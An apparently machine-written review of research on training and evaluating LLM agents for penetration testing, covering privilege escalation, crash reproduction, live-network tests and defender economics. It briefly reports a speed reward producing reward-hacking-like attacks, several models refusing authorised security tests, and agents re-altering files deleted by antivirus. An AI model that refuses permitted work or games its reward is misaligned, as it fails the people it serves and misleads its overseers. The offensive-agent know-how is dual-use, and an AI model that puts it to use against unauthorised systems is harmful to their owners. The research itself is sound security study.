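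In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on one consumer graphics card, to perform Linux privilege escalation. In this task, an attacker with an ordinary account tries to become root, the administrator who can read and change everything on the machine. This usually means finding a mistake in the machine's setup, such as a password left in a file or a scheduled job that runs as root but that ordinary users can edit. To prove success, the agent has to read a random secret from a file that only root can open.

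The researchers tested each model on an existing benchmark of 12 such machines. They gave it ten runs per machine and measured how often it gained root access within 20 rounds. A round is one response from the model plus the commands it calls for, and the scaffold can run several commands at once.

The researchers took care to keep the benchmark out of the training data. Their generator builds practice machines with ten kinds of weakness and varies the usernames, passwords and file locations. They removed the benchmark's values from the generator and scanned every training example for them. For the weakness in which ordinary programs run with root's powers, the model practised on 24 programs, none of which appears in the benchmark. The researchers used a separate set of practice machines, again with different values, to choose between versions of the model, so the benchmark did not influence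 the choice.

Ten of the 12 test machines therefore have a kind of weakness the model saw in training, but with new details. Another lets users run every administrator command without a password, and the untrained model could already solve it. The last involves Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, and the researchers deliberately left this kind of weakness out of training.

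The model was first trained to imitate 2,000 successful trajectories from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open model, and then trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
| After imitation | 79.2% | $0.0027 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | about $0.012 |
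| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | $0.0285 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.1759 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning added 17 successes in 120 runs, 11 of them on two machines where the model had previously run out of rounds. On one it had tried too few likely passwords, and on the other it had not finished a multi-step attack in time. After reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in every run on 11 of the 12 machines and failed eight times on the other, the Docker machine.

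The second stage may add slightly less than these figures suggest. When Normann and colleagues repeated the test with 240 new runs per model, the fully trained model succeeded in 90.0% and the imitation-only model in 80.8%, a gap of nine points instead of 14. In the repeat, training also made the model less sensitive to its instructions. With much shorter instructions, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%, while the fully trained model's fell from 90.0% to 88.3%.

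With only five rounds, the small model succeeded in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Its training had covered these kinds of weakness and rewarded quick successes. In one run, it made nine different checks in the first round and gained root access in the fourth. Claude had no such training, and the standard instructions did not explicitly ask for efficiency. The result shows that specialisation helps on a narrow task, but not that the small model is better at hacking in general.

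In an earlier study, a professional penetration tester solved about 75% of the same machines, taking roughly five minutes each. That test had different limits on time and tools, so it allows only a rough comparison with the models.

### Should the teacher know the answer?

Normann and colleagues tested whether giving the teacher hints, as CTF-Dojo did, harms the student. They collected trajectories from a teacher that had the solution and from one that saw only what the student would see. They also varied how much of the teacher's reasoning they kept. Each version of the student then attempted 500 new practice runs:

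| Reasoning kept | Teacher had the solution | Teacher did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| A short rewrite | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| All of it | 65.2% | 73.2% |

The best student model learned from the full reasoning of a teacher model that was not given the solution. Such a teacher has to explore, so its trajectories show how it interpreted the evidence and recovered from dead ends. A teacher given the solution can go straight to the right file, and its trajectory then contains the step but no reason for it.

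The two setups also differed in the teacher's "thinking" mode, which was on when it had no solution and off when it had one. Its full trajectories were about two and a half times as long without the solution, so the student had far more text to learn from. The results support training on unaided, fully reasoned trajectories, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from hiding the solution.

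Muzsai and colleagues gave hints to the student itself during reinforcement learning, with mixed results. On new cryptography challenges, the models trained with and without hints solved about the same share within eight attempts. The model trained without hints was more consistent, solving 24% of the challenges in at least five of its eight attempts, compared with 14% for the model trained with hints. On picoCTF challenges, which cover many other topics, the model trained with hints did better.

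### Rewards for speed

A reward for success alone gives quick and slow attacks the same score. Normann and colleagues tried adding a bonus for using fewer rounds, a bonus for using less computing time, or both. They regularly tested each version on 100 runs with new practice machines.

| Reward | Success at the chosen point | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
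| With a bonus for fewer rounds | 90% | 75% |
| With a bonus for less time | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

The scores in the middle column are too close to rank. With every reward, success on new machines fell later in training while success on the training machines stayed high, which suggests the model was overfitting to them. Normann and colleagues therefore used a version from well before the end of training.

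The bonus for fewer rounds led to the largest drop. Models trained with it often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before they had evidence that the machine was vulnerable to them. This is likely to work on training machines that repeat the same ten kinds of weakness, but unlikely to work elsewhere. It resembles reward hacking, except that the attacks did work on the training machines. The time bonus discouraged this habit more directly, because each command reduced the bonus even when several ran in the same round.

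### When the training pays for itself

The small model costs about 83 times less per success than Claude Opus 4.7. The two training stages cost $121, which the savings would recover after about 700 successes. The $121 covers only the final training runs, not collecting the teacher's trajectories, trying other designs or testing.

The small model saves much less when compared with the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also more reliable. The difference is about a quarter of a cent per success, so it would take roughly 47,000 successes to recover the $121. Privacy is a stronger argument for the small model, because a company may not want to send passwords and details of its machines to an outside provider. The small model's weights need 8 gigabytes of memory and fit on a consumer graphics card, while the teacher's need about 160 gigabytes.

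### Rewarding the right crash

Many security tasks are harder to check than whether an agent has become root. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two large general-purpose models, Flash and the larger Pro, which the Chinese electronics company trained with reinforcement learning on coding, office work, design and security. Security made up 4% of the tasks. As on CyberGym, the agent has to write an input that triggers a known memory flaw. Xiaomi chose this task partly because OSS-Fuzz, a public project that automatically tests open-source software, offers tens of thousands of confirmed flaws to practise on.

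A large C or C++ program may have dozens of places where an input can make it crash, so the check must recognise the specific crash the task requires. Xiaomi considers CyberGym's patched-version test too inaccurate for this. The test rejects a correct input if the patched version still crashes because the repair was incomplete, and it can accept an unrelated crash if other changes in the patched version remove it.

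In training, such errors make the model more likely to repeat wrong approaches and less likely to repeat correct ones. Suppose that one of eight attempts triggers the right flaw, another triggers an unrelated crash, and the check accepts only the crash. Relative to the average reward of 0.125, the crash scores +0.875 and the correct attempt scores −0.125, the same as the six that achieved nothing.

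Xiaomi replaced the patched-version test with a comparison of crash reports. Tools such as AddressSanitizer record the type of error and the chain of functions running when it occurred. The new check accepts an input only if the error type matches the one in the original report and the crash occurs in the same function of the project's own code. The check always gives the same result for the same input and takes almost no compute. Xiaomi had rejected language models as judges because their verdicts could vary.

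The new check can still make mistakes, because two different flaws of the same type may lie in one function, and a single flaw may cause crashes in different places depending on the input. Xiaomi takes the task description from the crash report, so the agent knows exactly which type of error to cause and where. This avoids the vague or wrong descriptions Xiaomi found in CyberGym, but gives the agent more specific information than a typical public report of a flaw would.

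The clearest measurement of the training gain comes from a smaller model that Xiaomi released for other researchers. Qwen3.5-9B scored 5.7% on Xiaomi's own test of reproducing flaws. Its score rose to 31.3% after it learned to imitate data from the larger MiMo models, and to 47.0% after reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 16 percentage points on tasks of the same kind as those in training. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from the better check.

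### Training only the planner

Reinforcement learning on long attacks takes a lot of computation, because a single attempt can take minutes and use millions of tokens. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) avoid training on all of that text by dividing the work between two models. A planner writes a short strategy that covers where to look in the code, what kind of input to build and how to test it, and a second model carries out the strategy. The researchers train only the planner, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with rewards for partial progress. After each attempt, the system records what happened, and the planner uses this record to revise its strategy.

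The planner trained on 260 CyberGym tasks, and the researchers tested it on another 200. With GPT-5.5 carrying out the strategies, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 23.5% |
| Eight independent attempts | 63.0% |
| Successive attempts that learn from earlier ones | 77.0% |
| Mastermind, up to eight attempts | 84.5% |

Most of the rise from 23.5% came from trying again and remembering earlier failures. The trained planner accounts for at most the last 7.5 points, or 15 of the 200 tasks. It also raised the scores of two models it had not been built around, GPT-5.4 mini from 45.0% to 60.0% and GLM 5.1 from 58.5% to 71.0%. The planner writes its strategies in plain English, so other models can follow them.

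A separate test gives some support to the idea that a usable plan helps models more than the answer does. GPT-5.4 mini solved 23.5% of tasks with no strategy, 32.0% with the benchmark's own solution, and 39.5% with a strategy written for the task.

Du and colleagues also had to keep the planner from repeating itself, because attempts that follow the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves GRPO little to compare. They asked for eight different kinds of strategy on each task. For example, one starts from an existing test file, and another assumes that the program uses memory after releasing it.

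### What transfers

The skills transfer well to new examples of a familiar problem and much less reliably beyond that:

| Training | Close to the training tasks | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | New easy cryptography challenges: 88–90% within eight attempts | picoCTF: 8–18% within eight attempts |
| Bradway and colleagues, reinforcement learning only | New hiding techniques: from 11.6% to 27.6% | InterCode-CTF: from 23% to 32% |
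| Bradway and colleagues, with brief imitation first | New hiding techniques: from 11.6% to 43.6% | InterCode-CTF: 23% before and after |
| Normann and colleagues | New machines with familiar weaknesses: 100 of 100 runs | Docker: 2 of 10 runs |

The paper by Muzsai and colleagues gives the untrained model's cryptography score as 35% in one place and 10% in another, but the gain is large either way. On picoCTF, the untrained model scored between 7% and 10%, so the version trained without hints barely improved. The agent was also poorly equipped for this test, since 95 of the 120 challenges came with files it could not process efficiently.

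In the experiments by Bradway and colleagues, the model that did best on new hiding techniques gained nothing on InterCode-CTF. Its initial imitation stage was meant only to teach the format of the practice tasks, but may have made the model more specialised in those tasks. The researchers trained each version once, and the difference on InterCode-CTF is nine challenges out of 100, so chance could explain much of it. Even so, a high score on practice tasks was a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Results also depended on the type of challenge. Without the imitation stage, the model went from solving one of 15 forensics challenges to six, probably because searching a machine for hidden data is close to what it had practised.

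The Docker machine most directly tests whether the training transfers to a new kind of weakness. In every failed run, the model noticed that its account could use Docker, and it usually became root inside a container. But it couldn't use this to take control of the machine itself, and it spent its remaining rounds starting more containers and trying passwords. Allowing 60 rounds raised its successes only from two to three in ten. Gemma 4 31B solved this machine every time without special training. The small model had apparently learned to search and persist, but it lacked a piece of knowledge that the larger model had from its original training, and reinforcement learning can't reward a step that the model never tries.

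This result covers one withheld weakness and one small model, so it can't show how often such transfer fails. A larger model might know enough about most weaknesses to apply the same habits to them.

Xiaomi's large models give some evidence about transfer to a different task. They practised making programs crash, and Xiaomi also tested them on turning flaws into working exploits:

| Test | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro |
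|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing flaws) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC Bench Pro (reproducing complex flaws) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench (stages of an exploit) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym (complete exploits) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

The new models improved on all four tests, but their other training also differed from MiMo-V2.5's, so the gains don't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Xiaomi used its new method to correct CyberGym's test environments, so the scores of 94.0 and 95.1 aren't directly comparable with Claude Mythos Preview's 83%. CyberGym and Xiaomi's training tasks also both draw on OSS-Fuzz.

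Flash and Pro are equally good at reproducing the flaws in CyberGym, but Pro completes about three times as many exploits. A model that has learned to trigger known flaws evidently needs further skill to exploit them, and that skill seems to depend on the model's general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3 on ExploitGym, well ahead of both.

Transfer to a different scaffold looks more promising, though the evidence comes from ordinary programming. Xiaomi trained a model in four simple scaffolds and tested it in three others, including Codex and Claude Code. Its average score in the unfamiliar scaffolds rose from about 50% to 66% during training. Training a security agent in several scaffolds might therefore help it avoid learning habits specific to one.

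These rewards may also not teach an agent to recognise a secure target. Every machine in the test by Normann and colleagues had a way to become root, so the experiment did not measure whether the agent would report false weaknesses on a secure machine or know when to stop. The secret file prevents a false claim from counting as a success, but an agent rewarded only for becoming root gets no credit for correctly reporting that it found no way to do so.

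## Do the gains hold outside practice targets?

Nearly all the results so far come from prepared targets. The testers usually knew that a flaw existed, they could check whether an attack had succeeded, and a failed attempt used up little more than computing time. On a real network, there is no flag to confirm that the agent has succeeded, and most machines contain nothing it can use. The network may keep the effects of failed attempts, as stateful targets do, and its defenders may respond to them. The steps of an attack also depend on each other, so a password found on one machine may become useful only hours later, on another.

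### Ten professionals and eight agents on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with ten professionals on the computer science networks of a large research university, which contained about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. The university scanned the networks for flaws every month and set deadlines for repairs. Each professional received $2,000 and an account with a student's permissions, and worked for up to ten hours over four days.

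The agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals. Six were existing set-ups: OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, MAPTA, Incalmo, and two versions of CyAgent, the scaffold made for Cybench. The other two were versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built for long attacks. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and gives tasks to sub-agents that work in parallel. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the software summarises the supervisor's progress and starts a new session. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other alternated between five supervising models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

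There were no flags to capture, so people judged every submission. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, from one point for a minor disclosure to eight for a critical flaw. The difficulty score was higher if the participant had exploited the flaw rather than only confirmed it existed.

| Participant | Rank | Valid submissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 1, 3–6, 8–10, 12, 13 | 69 of 71 (97%) | 25.4–111.4 |
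| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 6 of 11 (55%) | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 19.4 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA, Incalmo | – | No findings | – |

The multi-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its ranking depends little on the scoring formula, since it also came second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. But the professionals found 49 different flaws between them, so one agent could not have replaced the team. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS did it using the same underlying models.

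ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows machine through a remote-access web page. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS found the same page, reported minor configuration faults and moved on. However, both versions broke into an old server where the professionals had given up. Its management page used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to load it.

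The researchers also gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It could apparently carry out these attacks but had not recognised where to look.

ARTEMIS's model fees were $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 an hour with several models. The average US penetration tester earns about $60 an hour. The paper's abstract compares that salary with the $18 version, but it was the $59 version that came second. At these rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the multi-model version and $87 for the average professional. The agents' figures leave out the cost of the researcher who watched every run and could stop it.

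The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show how far ARTEMIS would have got against an active defence. Most penetration tests also last one or two weeks. The researchers considered their sample too small for statistical tests. An appendix appears to say that they designed a second version of the scaffold after studying how one professional worked on this network. If so, they may have partly adapted ARTEMIS to the target.

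Cybench scores would not have predicted these results. GPT-5 solved 45.9% of the benchmark's challenges with CyAgent and 48.6% with ARTEMIS, a difference of about one challenge. On the university network, switching from CyAgent to ARTEMIS raised GPT-5's score from 19.4 to 53.2. This was probably in part because ARTEMIS kept working for the full ten hours, while CyAgent stopped after less than two. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. With CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than GPT-5 on Cybench but slightly better on the university network.

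### Did automatic triage help?

Before ARTEMIS submits a finding, a triage module reviews it. The module first checks that the report describes a plausible flaw within the permitted scope, and that the agent has not already reported it. It then tries to reproduce the flaw. If either step fails, the module returns the finding to the supervisor with an explanation. Otherwise it rates the flaw's severity and writes the final report. The module cost less to run than either the supervisor or the sub-agents.

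Lin and colleagues write that triage greatly reduces the risk of false positives, but they did not test ARTEMIS without it. Both versions of ARTEMIS had the triage module, yet their shares of valid submissions differed by 27 percentage points. The other two scaffolds that used GPT-5 had no triage, and their shares were at least as high as that of ARTEMIS with GPT-5. The numbers are tiny, and ARTEMIS attempted more difficult attacks, so its share might have been lower without the module. Even with triage, neither version came close to the professionals' 97%.

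Reproducing a finding can repeat a mistake without exposing it. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in to a device with its default password because the server had replied "200 OK", the code for a successful request. But the server had rejected the password and returned the login page. A module that repeats the login gets the same code, so it will catch the mistake only if it also checks the page. The module also let through a duplicate, which its first step should have stopped.

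### Eight simulated company networks

Few researchers can test agents on a live network. AgentCyberRange, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, recreates some of the difficulties of a live network in tests that others can rerun. One half contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The other half has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 43 are part of a route through a network and 113 are decoys. Some networks have honeypots or antivirus software, and in some a language model acts as a defender and responds to suspicious activity.

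The researchers gave six combinations of model and scaffold three attempts at each task, with a limit of two hours per attempt. GPT-5.5 in Codex did best:

| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Success in at least one of three attempts | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Average success with the most detailed hints | 33.0% | 46.3% |

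Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code came second on average in both halves, with 14.5% on the web applications and 15.0% on the networks. The network figure excludes 12 attempts in which the model refused to continue.

In the web applications, the main obstacle was finding the right page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling the agents which pages had flaws raised their success rate by up to 22 percentage points.

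Hints helped less on the company networks. A map of the network made little difference to several agents. Even when the researchers named the exact weaknesses, the best agent's success rate stayed below 50%. The agents still had to work out which machine each hint applied to, find a way to reach that machine, and use what they gained there to attack the next one.

In one network, the intended route began with a flaw in the company's internal wiki. The wiki contained a password for the company's source-code server, and the code there revealed a flaw in another application. Agents broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they never found the rest of the route. Liu and colleagues then tried PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold designed for penetration testing, on the tasks that every other agent had failed, and it failed in the same way.

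Results varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the web flaws in total, but it found 14 of them in only one of its three attempts. On one network, it used a ready-made tool and failed to break into a service, then succeeded in another attempt by writing its own exploit. It might not have had that second attempt on a live network.

The agents were good at getting around some defences. For example, when antivirus software deleted a malicious file, an agent could alter it and quickly regain access. But the agents were poor at staying unnoticed, and they repeatedly attacked honeypots and left warnings in the logs. The benchmark counts a machine as compromised no matter how many alarms the agent sets off, so its success rates probably overstate what the same agents could do against an alert security team.

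The rates may instead be too low for current models. Liu and colleagues published them in June 2026, and the two-hour limit is short for a long attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed far more than two hours to break into AISI's Zero Energy network.

### Losing track between stages

Agents made similar mistakes across the literature Markovic describes. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. They divided an attack into seven stages, from looking over the target to keeping access after a break-in, and found that success at single stages did not carry over to whole attacks. They attribute most failed moves between machines to the agent's outdated picture of the network, which may lead it to try a password that no longer works or a route that has closed.

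The reviewers recommend that an agent record where each password it finds came from, whose it is, where the agent may try it and when it expires. This resembles the check on intermediate steps discussed earlier, but it also protects the owner of the network. Trying a password on the wrong account wastes one attempt in a practice environment, but on a company's network it may lock an employee out.

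Benchmark designers rarely need to consider such side effects because their targets can be reset. The reviewers want evaluations to measure locked accounts, interrupted services and triggered alarms, and to check whether the agent restores the files and permissions it changed. Companies that test live systems seem to be cautious about giving AI control. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research by CREST, which accredits security testing companies. Among providers of tests that imitate specific real attackers, 81% use AI beyond experimentation, but they give it limited autonomy.

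Incalmo, one of the agents that found nothing at the university, did much better in a separate evaluation on simulated networks. According to Markovic, it reached its targets in 37 of 40 networks, while the strongest alternative reached them in three. At the university it stalled in the early stages of exploring the network, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid task structure. A fixed structure can help an agent connect the steps of an attack on the kind of network its designers had in mind, but it can also leave the agent stuck on other kinds.

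### Moving the plan outside the model

CheckMate, presented by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, uses a more flexible structure. In classical planning, an older branch of AI, a program works from a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the program can use it, and effects, which become true afterwards. For example, a scan may reveal that a server runs a particular application. This satisfies the precondition for looking up the application's known flaws, which in turn may make an exploit available.

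Traditional planners need to know the effects in advance, but nobody knows what a scan will find until it has finished. CheckMate therefore works in a loop:

1. The planning program lists every action whose preconditions currently hold.
2. A language model chooses the most promising one.
3. An agent carries it out, usually by filling in the details of a prepared command.
4. A language model or a fixed rule translates the output into new facts for the planner.

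The planner stores the facts and the completed actions, so the model doesn't have to keep track of them. The model also can't overlook an option or return to one it has already tried.

The researchers tested CheckMate on 120 applications from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software, and disguised the targets' names. They report that its success rate was more than 20% higher than Claude Code's with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best existing system they tried. CheckMate gained an interactive session on the target in 88% of its attempts.

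On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 and took under eight minutes, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. It was also more consistent. When the researchers repeated tasks three times, CheckMate succeeded every time on all of them, while Claude Code did so on 75%. In one case, CheckMate needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code abandoned a standard scan because it lacked permission, which it could have granted itself, and wrote its own scanning programs instead.

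Better planning doesn't explain all of this. CheckMate's list of actions includes a large number of specialised tools and ready-made exploits, which Claude Code often overlooked. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave Claude Code either a searchable library of such tools or a structured plan that it had to keep up to date:

| System | Median cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1.43 | 12.7 minutes |
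| With a structured plan | $1.11 | 10.6 minutes |
| With a library of tools | $0.86 | 11.8 minutes |
| CheckMate | $0.56 | 6.9 minutes |

The library saved more money, and the plan saved more time. CheckMate, which combines ready-made tools with an external planner, did better than either. But all four systems broke into every target at least once, so this test measures efficiency more than ability.

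The advantage may also be smaller on a real network. Each Vulhub target is a single application with a known flaw, often one with a ready-made exploit. The targets offered little chance to test movement between machines, where an external record of facts might help most. A planner also can't propose an attack that is missing from its list, and if the model misreads a tool's output, the planner will use the false fact in its plans.

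### Special training or a stronger general model?

An agent's success is hard to divide into shares for the model, the scaffold and any special training, because these often depend on each other. The CheckMate researchers took their strongest existing system, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and replaced one half at a time. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in a different scaffold, then ran Claude Code's scaffold with o4-mini, a weaker model. Neither combination pinpointed an exploitable weakness in any target, so on these tasks Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code's scaffold were each of little use without the other.

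A large enough improvement in the model can still make a very large difference, though. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but both of its successors, which are also general models, succeeded.

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, argue for specialisation. They compared six general models with two security models they had trained from an 80-billion-parameter open model. In the first test, each model classified short pieces of code as flawed or safe. The specialised defensive model wrongly flagged 9.7% of the safe pieces, compared with 15–46% for the general models, and had the best balance of precision and recall. Its scores imply a recall of about 84%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 92% but flagged 43% of the safe code.

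About half of the test pieces contained a flaw, far more than in ordinary software. If only one piece in 100 had a flaw, about 8% of the specialised model's warnings would be right, compared with about 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Specialisation would make the list of warnings much shorter, but people or a further check would still have to sort through it.

In the second test, agents attacked five web applications with 118 flaws, without access to the source code. General models found 4–8% of the flaws, or 10–19% with a browser and professional testing tools. Agents that followed a detailed testing procedure for each type of flaw detected more than half. That last figure was measured within types of flaw rather than across all 118, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The procedures also worked with Claude and Gemini. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to method rather than scale,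 which is a stronger argument for a better scaffold than for a specialised model.

The comparison deserves some caution because the researchers also built the specialised models, the procedures and the web applications. They write that the final check in their most structured system can't produce false positives "by construction", but report only that the system's false positive rate is below 20%. Part of the specialised models' advantage also comes from willingness rather than skill, since GPT-5.4 refused legitimate tests in two or three of every five runs.

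*Pen-Strategist* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as a planner. The trained model supplied the strategy for PentestGPT, an earlier penetration-testing assistant, on picoCTF challenges. PentestGPT's successes rose from 5 to 17, slightly more than with GPT-5 in the same role. On practice challenges, then, training can make up for a large difference in model size. But general models can overtake such specialists, as DeepSeek v4 Flash overtook the Cyber-Zero models.

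A real network also contains many kinds of weakness. The professionals at the university found flaws in systems including mail servers, databases, shared folders and remote-management pages. The small Linux model that Normann and colleagues trained did well on the kinds of weakness in its training but usually failed on the one kind left out. It might be more useful as a sub-agent in a system like ARTEMIS, where a general model could explore the network and, whenever it gained an ordinary account on a Linux machine, call on the specialist.

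## Whom do more reliable agents help?

People who repair software and people who want to break into it can all use an agent that finds real flaws and proves they exist. Better checks and training help both groups. Which side gains more depends largely on whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers find and use them.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

A company has the source code of its own products, including the parts it never publishes. It can also run and reset test copies of them, so it can use nearly all the checks that make agents more reliable. An attacker can do the same with open-source software, but when attacking a company's network, they usually see only what the servers send back.

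Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used these advantages on a large scale. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) recounts that early trials with models such as GPT-4, which only read the code, gave too many false positives to be practical. In the later system, an agent writes and runs a test case for each suspected flaw and dismisses what it can't reproduce. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox through 2025, and 423 in April 2026. It found 271 of the 423 with Claude Mythos Preview and rated 180 of those as high severity.

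The rise began before April, with 25 fixes in January, 61 in February and 76 in March, according to figures that Willison, a software developer, gives from Mozilla's chart. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, so part of the April surge is a backlog that Mozilla has to clear only once. Mozilla rates severity by the type of crash and generally doesn't build exploits, so the count doesn't show how many attacks the fixes prevented.

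According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla's Holley argues that the trend favours defenders. As long as people can find flaws that machines miss, an attacker can spend months looking for just one. If machines find everything that people can, attackers lose this advantage.

Developers need a very thorough search to remove every exploitable flaw from a program. If a program has 20 such flaws and its developers have a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one, they remove all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9 to the twentieth power). With a 99% chance for each flaw, they remove all 20 about 82% of the time. But attackers still have to find any flaws that remain, and if their agent is similar to the developers', it will probably miss the same ones. Developers therefore gain most if they search before attackers have a model as good as theirs.

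Defenders can also change the target so that a whole class of attacks stops working. Researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the browser, by tampering with template objects that other code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable. According to logs, its agents later tried many times to escape this way, but the change stopped them.

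### Fewer false reports, but more work

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repairs. Few open-source projects have that many contributors. Curl, a free program for transferring data, has a small team but perhaps 30 billion installations, its founder Stenberg writes in *The pressure*. From 2019, the project paid more than $100,000 in rewards for reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then reports written with AI began to arrive in large numbers, and many described flaws that did not exist. Anyone could produce one in minutes, but the maintainers sometimes needed a long time to disprove it. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

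By April the reports had improved sharply, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*:

| Period | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | – | Over 15% |
| 2025 | More than twice the earlier rate | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Ending the rewards may have discouraged some of the worst reports, so better models don't necessarily explain the whole change. But maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including the Linux kernel and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

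The maintainers of curl had more reports to turn down in spring 2026 than in 2025, even though the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities had tripled. For every 100 reports in an earlier period, curl received at least 200 in 2025, of which about 190 were not vulnerabilities. In spring 2026 it received about 400, of which about 340 were not.

Stenberg wrote in October that invented reports had practically gone (*ignore the slop*, 2026). Reporters now often supply a working proof of concept, which used to be a difficult part of their job. But about ten reports were arriving each day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*, 2026). Each takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer (Stenberg, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours to assess, though the repair itself is usually quick.

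In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects at their request. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The fix suggested for the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

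The scanner's precision was therefore 91% if any real bug counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the second figure is lower than it would have been a year earlier. Still, ordinary bugs made up 80% of the scanner's reports, compared with only about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes reports in which a model combines options that no real application is likely to use together. A test can confirm that such a combination produces an unexpected result, but not that the result would ever harm anyone.

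Proofs are still useful to people who run the software. Oke and colleagues sampled the 1,560 advisories that GitHub's database published in May 2026 after review, and estimated that about half lacked a proof of exploitability. Without one, readers can't easily tell whether their own installation is at risk. But publishing a proof also gives attackers a starting point.

### What a failed attempt costs an attacker

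An attacker doesn't need a complete list of flaws, since one may be enough. False findings also matter less, because the attacker can test them on a private copy and discard those that fail. The reward for a success can be large. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* cites an estimate that ransomware alone brings attackers more than a billion dollars a year. The $36 that Wei and colleagues spent on improving an agent is negligible by comparison.

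This argument is weaker when the attack has to work on a live network, where a failure may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defenders notice and stop the attacker after a failed attempt with probability d. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of getting in is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Here are the results for two invented agents:

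| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Agent succeeds on 5% of attempts | Agent succeeds on 30% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 10% | 46% |

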